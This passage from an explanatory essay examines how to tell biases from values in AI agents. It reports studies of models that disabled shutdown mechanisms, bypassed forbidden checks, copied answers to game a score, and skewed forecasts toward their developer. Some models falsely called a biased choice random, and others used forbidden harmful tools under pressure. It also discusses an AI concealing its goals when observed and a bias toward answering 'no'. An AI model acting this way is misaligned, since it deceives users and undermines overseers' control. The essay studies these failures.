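3. Any pair has an opposite. Define −*p* as the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. The two minus signs then cancel, so (−*p*, −*R*) fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, but has exactly the opposite values.

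The argument depends on using a programming language in which such small steps take few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long. They also find that preferring simplicity still fails when they count a program's running time as well as its length.

They only conjecture that the right pair is much more complicated than the empty ones, mainly because human biases take a lot of detail to describe. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But those details also appear in people's behaviour, so any program for the behaviour has to include them. If an agent works by planning towards a goal, the shortest program for its behaviour may also plan towards a goal. This is plausible for the simulated birds, which Sorg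 and colleagues built from a planner and an internal reward, but less clear for a person or a large neural network.

The opposite pair survives this objection because it is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for short programs barely counts against it. Physicists could also add two cancelling minus signs to their laws, which would be harmless because the predictions would stay the same. The signs matter here because someone wants to take *R* out of the pair and act on it.

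So an observer needs an assumption about what counts as an error, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must share many such assumptions.

### Assuming particular errors

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and one bias, hyperbolic discounting. A person with this bias values a reward *d* days away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a higher *k* means more impatience. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the $100.

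In one experiment, a simulated person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after a detour that avoids a donut shop. A model of rational choice with random slips infers that the person prefers donuts. The model by Evans and colleagues can explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation, and gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This near-even split is weak support for the model, and agreement with people could only show that the model is built on the same assumptions they make.

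Even the right assumption may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a procrastinator who is thinking of joining a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* = 1, the plan looks good at home and bad at the gym:

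$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1 \qquad \text{but later} \qquad -16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

If the procrastinator doesn't foresee the change of mind, they join and then go home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future still can't tell from the person's behaviour what they would do if they discounted it consistently.

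Comparing the procrastinator with a second person shows why. This person enjoys owning a gym membership, which is worth 1 to them, but dislikes exercise, which is worth −1 and brings no benefit later. So they join the gym and then go home without exercising. They make the same choices as the procrastinator, and each preference is equally strong. But if neither of them discounted the future, the procrastinator would gain 14 by exercising once at the gym, while the second person would still lose 1, so only the procrastinator is making a mistake.

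An observer can tell these two people apart by offering each of them, before they join, a free contract that obliges them to exercise. The procrastinator has no reason to refuse, since they plan to exercise anyway. The second person refuses because the contract would spoil a pleasant purchase. However, this identifies a bias only if the observer trusts what people want in advance more than what they want at the gym. An observer who trusted what they want at the gym more would call the original plan the mistake.

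Observers can also be wrong about which errors an agent makes. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For instance, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes it saw both concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

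*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the assumed model of an agent can lead to very large errors about what the agent wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also finds that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if someone designs them to. But under conditions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error about what the agent wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. So a roughly correct account of an agent's biases may be good enough. For people, such an account can draw on decades of psychology research, but an AI system may make mistakes that no person makes.

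### Looking inside the agent

Two agents that behave identically may work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident.

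If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether her behaviour came from a bias or a value. A money-seeking Alice calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. A flattering Alice estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance. The parts of a neural network have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each part represents, as Mini and colleagues did for the channels that tracked cheese in their small maze network.

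Current tools for telling a bias from a value in language models are limited. The AI company Anthropic gave AI agents a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked them whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Some agents also had tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none did better than an agent with only the transcript. This result gives little reason to expect that today's tools can settle disputes about a model's values, although a tool could fail at this task and still help to separate beliefs from wants.

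### Giving the agent more information or time

Another approach is to remove the supposed cause of an error and see whether the behaviour changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics (the investigation of why an AI model did something alarming), calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. The essay lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although they had been told to allow the shutdown. They stopped doing this when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

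The result was different for Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from China. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some software and save its work. Errors already in the software made the check fail, so the model had to either fix them all or bypass the check, which its instructions forbade. It bypassed the check 13% of the time.

The researchers tested two explanations. If the model was avoiding work, it should break the rule less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, and it never did. They concluded that the model was lazy. The invented coding assistant, by contrast, would stop checking even if another check took almost no work, and it would advise others to stop too, because it believes the code is finished.

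Such tests can be ambiguous. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a prompt for solving maths problems, but it often just copied the practice answers into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They attributed the copying to poor judgement. But a model that cared only about its score might also have stopped, because it could infer from the question that someone disapproved of copying. A clearer test would show the model its prompt failing on new problems, without indicating what the researchers wanted.

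All these tests assume that the new information changes what the agent knows but not what it wants. Without that assumption, the result doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from a bias or a value. A behaviour that persists after the agent gets better information may also exist because of an error. For example, the fear of snakes that Samuelson and Swinkels describe is a value, even though it exists because of bad beliefs.

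### Asking the agent

An agent's own account of its motives is useful but unreliable. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after further training on narrow sets of bad examples. When asked to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil, the original models averaged a misalignment score of 0.04, while a version of GPT-4.1 retrained on trivia questions averaged at least 0.56 on every scale. So self-reports can reflect a large change in how a model behaves.

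They are worse at identifying why a model did a particular thing. In a series of case studies from 2026, Aditya and Gerson asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. The model disclosed problems like this to the investors 65% of the time, and gave many reasons for doing so. Removing the ethically troubling material cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, but ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The rate also varied with the recipient, from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords, so ethical concern alone can't explain the behaviour.

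People's own accounts can be just as hard to use. Someone might report a stranger for cheating in an exam but keep quiet about a friend. An observer who thinks everyone should be treated the same will call this a bias. The person may say they owe more to friends, in which case they are following their values. One could describe both cases to them together and ask whether they stand by what they did. If they are embarrassed and change their mind, favouring the friend was probably a mistake by their own standards.

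But their answer may depend on who is asking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which some people changed their minds after Slovic and Tversky argued with them about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. An answer that stays the same whichever side argues last is better evidence of a value. The same check would suit language models, which can also state a goal correctly and then fail to follow it.

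### Confusion and concealment

An agent may also hide what it wants. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) compares two imaginary AI gardeners whose owners both want natural-looking gardens full of native plants. Alpha has come to think that beauty means symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta knows what its owner wants but would rather grow plain grass, which is easier to look after. It puts in native flowers whenever the owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

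Young calls Alpha's problem goal drift, but it is closer to an explicit goal error. Let *A* be the agent's actual goal, *B* its behaviour, and *O* whether anyone is observing it (1 if so, 0 if not). Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the two gardeners, Young expects

$$\text{Alpha:} \;\; I(A;B \mid O=1) \approx I(A;B \mid O=0) \qquad \text{Beta:} \;\; I(A;B \mid O=1) \ll I(A;B \mid O=0)$$

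Alpha's behaviour reveals its goal equally well whether or not anyone is watching, but Beta's reveals much less when someone is. Young proposes a simple experiment to test this and admits that nobody can yet measure a language model's goals directly. The formula also can't describe a single model with one fixed goal, because mutual information is zero for anything that never varies. Researchers would need many models with different known goals to use it. In practice, they can compare how one model acts when it believes someone is watching and when it doesn't.

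A difference in behavior doesn't prove concealment, since a model might take more care when a task seems important. It is more informative alongside other tests. Young suggests that an assistant that agrees with users who are wrong might sincerely aim to please them, or might know better and flatter them only under evaluation. It might also make an honest error by giving the user's opinion too much weight as evidence. These explanations lead to different predictions.

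| Why the assistant agrees | If it learns that this user is usually wrong | If it learns that this user likes correction | If it believes that nobody will rate its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trusts the user's opinion too much | Stops agreeing | Keeps agreeing | Keeps agreeing |
| It values the user's approval | Keeps agreeing | Stops agreeing | Keeps agreeing |
| It wants a good rating and hides what it thinks | Keeps agreeing | Stops agreeing | Stops agreeing |

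A real assistant may do some of each. The last test is also the hardest to run, because the model has to believe that nobody will rate it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when an agent can tell when it is being evaluated, a limited number of behavioural tests may not be enough to identify its objective.

Even if an agent concealed nothing, its behaviour could reflect either a bias or a value. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Discounting evidence sounds like a bias, but recklessness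 suggests that the models cared too little about harm. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the models unmistakable evidence that a system is real and seeing whether they stop.

### What a claim of bias has to specify

To make a testable claim that an AI system is biased, someone has to name the value the system fails to serve, and give evidence for that value that doesn't come from the disputed behaviour. They also have to say what information, time or ability would correct the error, and why providing it wouldn't change the system's values or reveal what the testers hope to see. Finally, they have to say what result would prove them wrong.

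The claim about the coding assistant would be that it values correct code but trusts passing tests too much. Evidence that it values correct code is that it fixes any bug someone shows it, even when it believes nobody will rate the result. To correct the bias, its developers can let it discover how many bugs a beginner's tests miss. If it then re-checks the refund script, that supports the claim. If it understands how weak the tests are and still delivers the script unchecked, the claim is probably wrong, and the assistant cares less about correct code than its developers thought.

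## Errors of judgement in current language models

Researchers have found many errors of judgement in language models, although few of their tests meet all of those conditions. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tests 45 models for eight biases known from human psychology. The models gave the biased answer in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger model size reduced this rate by up to 39.5%, and more specific prompts reduced it by up to 14.9%.

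Some of those answers may come from a learned bias, and others from a limitation such as weak arithmetic. Still others may be noise, meaning that the same model answers differently when asked again. Baker's argument requires errors that consistently push in the same direction, which noise alone does not produce.

### Settling too early

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google, on a game with 10 or 20 buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own average. The model isn't told the averages, and it has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to choose between pressing the best button so far and trying others that might be better.

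The models tended to find a button that gave fairly high rewards and stay with it. Over 64 games with ten buttons, the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, tried only 40% of the buttons on average. The models with 9 and 27 billion weights tried 65%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. When the models had to choose without first reasoning in writing, all three tried about a quarter of the ten buttons.

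The smallest model also tended to copy earlier choices. When the researchers gave it invented records in which one button was pressed repeatedly, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, however low the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from learning to predict text, where repeating what came before is often right. If so, copying is a learned bias that mostly disappears in larger models.

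Early settling is different, because the largest model could work out that it was a mistake. A standard rule for such games, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score. In its textbook form, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average the button has paid so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it and *t* is the number of presses in total. The player presses the button with the highest score. After 20 presses, a button that has paid an average of 0.5 over 12 presses scores 1.21. One that paid 0.1 on its only press scores 2.55, so it deserves another try, and an untried button comes before both.

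Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This failure to act on a correct calculation is called the *knowing-doing gap*.

The largest model's early settling looks like a bias, at least measured against the goal in its instructions, rather than a limit on what it can calculate. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, which suggests that it uses information properly once it has it. The model explores too little far more often than too much, but this doesn't always hurt its results. With twenty buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models lost less than UCB did,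 because UCB used so many presses exploring. Settling early suits short games but would start to lose in longer ones.

The researchers then trained the two smaller models on the game with reinforcement learning, and both earned more. The smallest model at first tried fewer buttons, but ended up trying 12% more of them than before training. Its rate of copying a button that appeared up to ten extra times in the record fell from 70% to 35%, but the rate stayed high when the button was repeated many times. These results show better exploration. They don't show whether training closes the knowing-doing gap, because the researchers measured that gap only in the largest model, which they did not train.

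Exploration rose further, from 50% to 70% of the buttons, when the language model received an extra point of reward for each new button it tried. As with Sorg and colleagues' bird, a reward for novelty made up for a weakness. The experiment does not show whether the model would keep seeking novelty in a game where novelty was no longer rewarded.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and all its versions are small. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, but they did not test any. Researchers have tested much newer models for biases in moral questions.

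### Moral questions and the word "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that language models often answer no to both of two opposite questions. For example, a model may say that someone on an important call shouldn't leave it to help their roommate, and also that they shouldn't stay on the call instead of helping. At least one of these answers must be a mistake, whatever the model values. The test therefore avoids much of the difficulty of telling a bias from a value, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

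*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with several hundred people. In dilemmas based on posts from a Reddit forum, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice, while the models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

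The models also preferred inaction. In questions about helping others at some cost to oneself, people chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not. This is weaker evidence of a bias than the contradictory answers, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model could have learned that as a value.

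*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text showed neither, and nor did Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the study's authors, blames the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that it contradicts another, and a cautious "no" may look responsible.

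If the biases raised the ratings, training fitted an error to the score, as Baker's argument requires. But the comparison involves a single family of models, and it shows only that the biases appeared during chatbot training, not that they raised the ratings. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested where cognitive biases in language models come from, and concluded that they originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. Both accounts could be partly right, if learning to predict text supplies many human tendencies and later training determines which of them show.

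Models may also favour the word "no" itself. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the researchers replaced the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions, answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these explanations in ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The experiment tested the models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked in some trials whether the model approved of a course of action and in others whether it opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and whether they were words or neutral labels. Huang scores each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

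With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no" by 0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the other 0.21. When Huang used neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for confirming or denying what the question proposed, so its apparent bias came almost entirely from wording and layout.

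GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse pattern. With reasoning off, it leaned towards "no" by only 0.08, which is within the margin of error, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But with neutral labels, it leaned by 0.42 towards confirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A tendency to agree, offset in yes-or-no questions by a similar-sized tendency to avoid the word "yes", would explain both results. This is an inference from Huang's numbers, but if it is correct, a current model has two offsetting errors that stay hidden until someone changes the labels.

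More reasoning reduced some leans but did not change others. Sonnet 4.5's lean shrank by 0.70, and Luna's fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. All of Opus 5's leans were small at maximum reasoning, but newer models did not generally lean less.

These leans matter most when the model is nearly undecided. Huang models the chance of choosing an option as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

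where θ is how strongly the model favours the option, *m* is the pull of the wording, *s* is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The plus sign applies when the wording favours the option, and the minus sign when it favours the alternative. Take *m* and *s* both equal to 0.2. An undecided model, with θ at zero, chooses the option 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. A model with θ at 0.8 chooses it 99% and 95% of the time. A test made up of easy cases can therefore miss a strong bias.

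### Forecasts that lean towards the developer

A model's own values can change its answers, as the wording did in the moral dilemmas. Qureshi (2026) discussed an example in a podcast interview with Owain Evans. When estimating the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst, Claude gave a lower figure if the user mentioned thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the interview, defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's wishes. In the bubble experiment, six models each answered a question 21,000 times, across three wordings. Most versions of the question named one of six AI companies as a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was another company. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus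 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such gap for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

A model might have thought the question was about whether that company was a good investment, which would make the company relevant. Betley and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the company appeared only as a tag on a sceptical tweet. The new question was whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models by 2035. Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic.

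The effects were much larger in a more unusual experiment. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet, money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold is the model's own median answer when no one mentions a bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should land on the good side half the time. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

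The models' written reasoning shows how this can happen. In one case, an estimate had to be under 40 million to favor the good cause. Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, lowered its guess for the number of spots per giraffe several times and stopped at 36 million, all while insisting that it was being honest. When Opus 4.8's first estimate favored the good cause, its final estimate did too 92% of the time. When its first estimate didn't, its final estimate switched to favoring the good cause 48% of the time. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate didn't favor the good cause.

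The invented coding assistant has the same kind of fault, because it decides when to stop checking based on something other than whether the answer is right. Each guess about giraffes may be reasonable on its own, but the bias comes from which guess the model stops at.

This could be a bias or a value. If Opus really wants to be accurate, it is a bias caused by one of its values, its liking for the good cause. The results give this some support, because Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all less affected at their maximum reasoning setting than at a lower one, as one would expect if they were trying to be fair and needed time to correct themselves.

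In a less excusable case, Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it had stated elsewhere. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model had a clock to use as a source of random numbers, because it often read the time before deciding which numbers stood for which activity. It fell to 0.14 when the model had a coin to flip, which leaves less room for interpretation. In some cases, a model's reasoning showed that it chose its favourite on purpose, but it told the user the choice was random. This may not be a mistake by the model's own standards, since it may care more about the friends' weekend than about doing what they asked.

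Either way, the effect is systematic. Betley and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from intended training. Developers train models to weigh some values against a user's instructions, for instance so that they refuse harmful requests, and this behavior may spread to questions where it only distorts the answer. Betley and colleagues add that this would not explain why the models' answers so rarely disclose the effect.

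### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is systematic at all. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The bias in this formula is statistical bias, the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Two imaginary models attempt a question whose answer is 10:

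| Four attempts | Statistical bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Both models are equally inaccurate. But if their errors add up over 100 such questions, the first model's total ends up 200 too high, because its errors all go in the same direction. The second model's errors mostly cancel, so its total is typically off by about 20, and nobody can predict whether it will be too high or too low.

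Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, repairing software and questions about AI safety. Failures were less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, and this held across all the tasks.

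Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain why longer attempts were less consistent. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still less consistent, though about equally accurate. However, telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for longer unprompted may have lost track of the problem, while a larger reasoning allowance gives it a chance to correct itself. That would fit the giraffe estimates, where a longer attempt often meant that the model had rejected its first answer.

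Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both the easy and the hardest general-knowledge questions. Their errors were more consistent on the easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. On the hard questions, statistical bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

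In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

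This may be right about individual failures, but a small lean in one direction can still matter more in the long run. Suppose a model's answers scatter by 2, as in the second row of the table, and are also too high by 0.2 on average. The lean accounts for only about 1% of the average squared error (0.04 of 4.04). But if the errors add up over 10,000 tasks, the lean contributes 2,000 to the total and the scatter typically about 200. So a model could look almost entirely incoherent and still move in one direction. The gap of 6.5 points in Opus 4.7's forecasts is this kind of lean, which can't be seen in any single answer and appears only in the average of thousands.

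A model can have a statistical bias on individual questions without its errors sharing a direction across questions. For example, it may always date one battle too early and another too late. The statistical bias that Hägele and colleagues measure can come from missing knowledge, a cognitive bias or a learned value, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes.

Averaging reduces only the random variation in a model's answers. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the statistical bias did not change. An agent working in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file.

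### Test questions and values

When a model answers the same chemistry question five different ways, its inconsistency is evidence about its ability in chemistry, but not clearly about its values. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers, because statistical bias is undefined without one, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were about right. Few of the tasks gave a model any reason to prefer a wrong answer. They also say that if developers train on a badly specified objective, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. The inconsistency of today's models on exams is therefore poor evidence about how a more capable model would pursue a goal it cared about.

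The safety questions bear more directly on values. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. A model with a firm wish to stay switched on would probably have been more consistent, unless it was hiding that wish.

Even questions about values may measure something other than values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and they reject the conclusions that earlier researchers drew from such tests. Huang partly answers this objection by having models rate each course of action on a scale. The ratings stayed fairly stable across 24 ways of asking and matched the decisions the models stated in their own words, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models do seem to hold steady opinions about familiar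 dilemmas, despite their unstable yes-or-no answers, but they might not act on those opinions.

Value leakage is better evidence, because those tests keep the correct answer the same and change only what the model might care about. It also appears when models do work. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them at random to four different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 picked answers credited to an older Claude model 37% of the time and those credited to GPT-4o 26% of the time. On a separate set of everyday questions, a general request to be fair and objective was enough to make the Claude agent ignore the labels, but an agent running GPT-5.4 had to be told explicitly to load only the questions and answers.

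Those results, too, depend on the set-up. The giraffe experiment used the models without the standing instructions they have in Anthropic's consumer app. Adding those instructions cut the effect by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. A model that shows no leakage may have good judgement, or it may have no preference about the outcome. The researchers found no leakage in higher-stakes tests of whether models would hide dangerous abilities.

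## How circumstances change what an agent does

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how much people's conduct depends on their character and how much on their situation. In a well-known experiment often cited as evidence that situation matters, Darley and Batson (1973, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*) asked students at a theological seminary to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. Some were to talk about careers for people with seminary training, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials pass him by. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

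Students in a hurry were more likely to walk past the man who needed help. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and none of the researchers' measures of religious outlook predicted who would help. The Duke Chronicle (2014) reports that only 16 of the 40 students gave any help. According to Stanford SPARQ, a psychology research centre, 63% of the unhurried students stopped, so fewer than 40% of the others helped. The groups were small, so these figures would change noticeably if a few students had acted differently.

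Defenders of character can reply that the hurried students had a reason to keep going, because someone was waiting for them. A person who puts appointments first and helps strangers when there is time may do so reliably for life. A single walk can't show whether these students were like that. Character also seemed to matter once a student had stopped, since the kind of help they gave was related to their type of religiosity.

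Some of the students who walked past may not have realised that anything was wrong. Darley and Batson allowed for this by scoring students 0 if they failed to notice that the man might need help and 1 if they noticed but didn't offer any. Hurry might reveal a disposition that a student already had, such as putting appointments before strangers, or it might distort one by keeping a student who would have put the stranger first from taking in what he saw.

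The same distinction applies to AI systems. A revealing situation changes which action the agent's values favour without affecting its judgement, while a distorting situation changes its judgement too. In the earlier notation for values *v*, errors and limits *b* and situations *s*, distortion means that *b* depends on *s*, so the policy π(*v*, *b*, *s*) becomes π(*v*, *b*(*s*), *s*).

If a situation reveals an agent's disposition, the agent's behaviour should depend on things it cares about, such as how much is at stake, and it should stand by its action after seeing the whole case. If the situation distorts the agent's judgement, its behaviour may depend on things that shouldn't matter by its own standards, such as what something is called, and the agent should act differently once someone points out what it missed.

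### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve language models jobs in simulated workplaces, where the risks involved computer security, biology, chemistry or AI systems that copy themselves. The models could finish each job with either of two tools, and the instructions made clear that both would achieve the same result. The instructions permitted one tool and forbade the other, describing the harm it would do.

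Whenever a model used the permitted tool correctly, it got back an error message and a notice that the fault lay elsewhere in the system. The model could keep trying, give up or break the rule. As long as it didn't break the rule, the researchers sent it up to twelve messages, each raising the pressure and attributed to more and more senior people. Depending on the run, the pressure came from deadlines, financial losses, dwindling resources, a threat to replace the model, an offer of more influence, or hints that nobody was checking.

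The score is the percentage of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless name for the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
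| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The rise in the average from 18.6% to 46.9% may not all come from pressure. A run without pressure had one round of up to twelve turns, while a run with pressure had up to thirteen such rounds, so the model had many more chances to break the rule. If a model has the same chance *h* of breaking it in every round, its chance of doing so at least once in thirteen rounds is

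$$1 - (1 - h)^{13}$$

For GPT-4o, *h* is 4.7%, and the formula gives 47%, almost exactly the observed figure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it gives 39%, half the observed figure, so something else must have raised that model's figure. For o3 it gives 25%, more than twice the observed figure. This is only a rough check because the rounds are not really independent, since a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. Still, it shows that an agent could appear to give in to pressure when it has only had more time to slip.

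In GPT-4o and one other model, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. A neutral reminder to continue might have had some of the same effect, and testing one would show how much.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the results. Their most common justification for using the tool anyway was that the task required it. This is consistent with a standing disposition to put finishing a task above following a rule, which shows only when the two conflict.

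A tool's name can also affect whether a model uses it. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". The tool still did the same thing, and the warning about its consequences changed only to use the new name. Renaming tools in this way raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. If o4-mini had avoided the tools only because of the harm, their names would not have mattered, so its caution must depend partly on alarming words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only about five points. It broke the rule most of the time under either name, so its results look more like a disposition.

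### The price of keeping a rule

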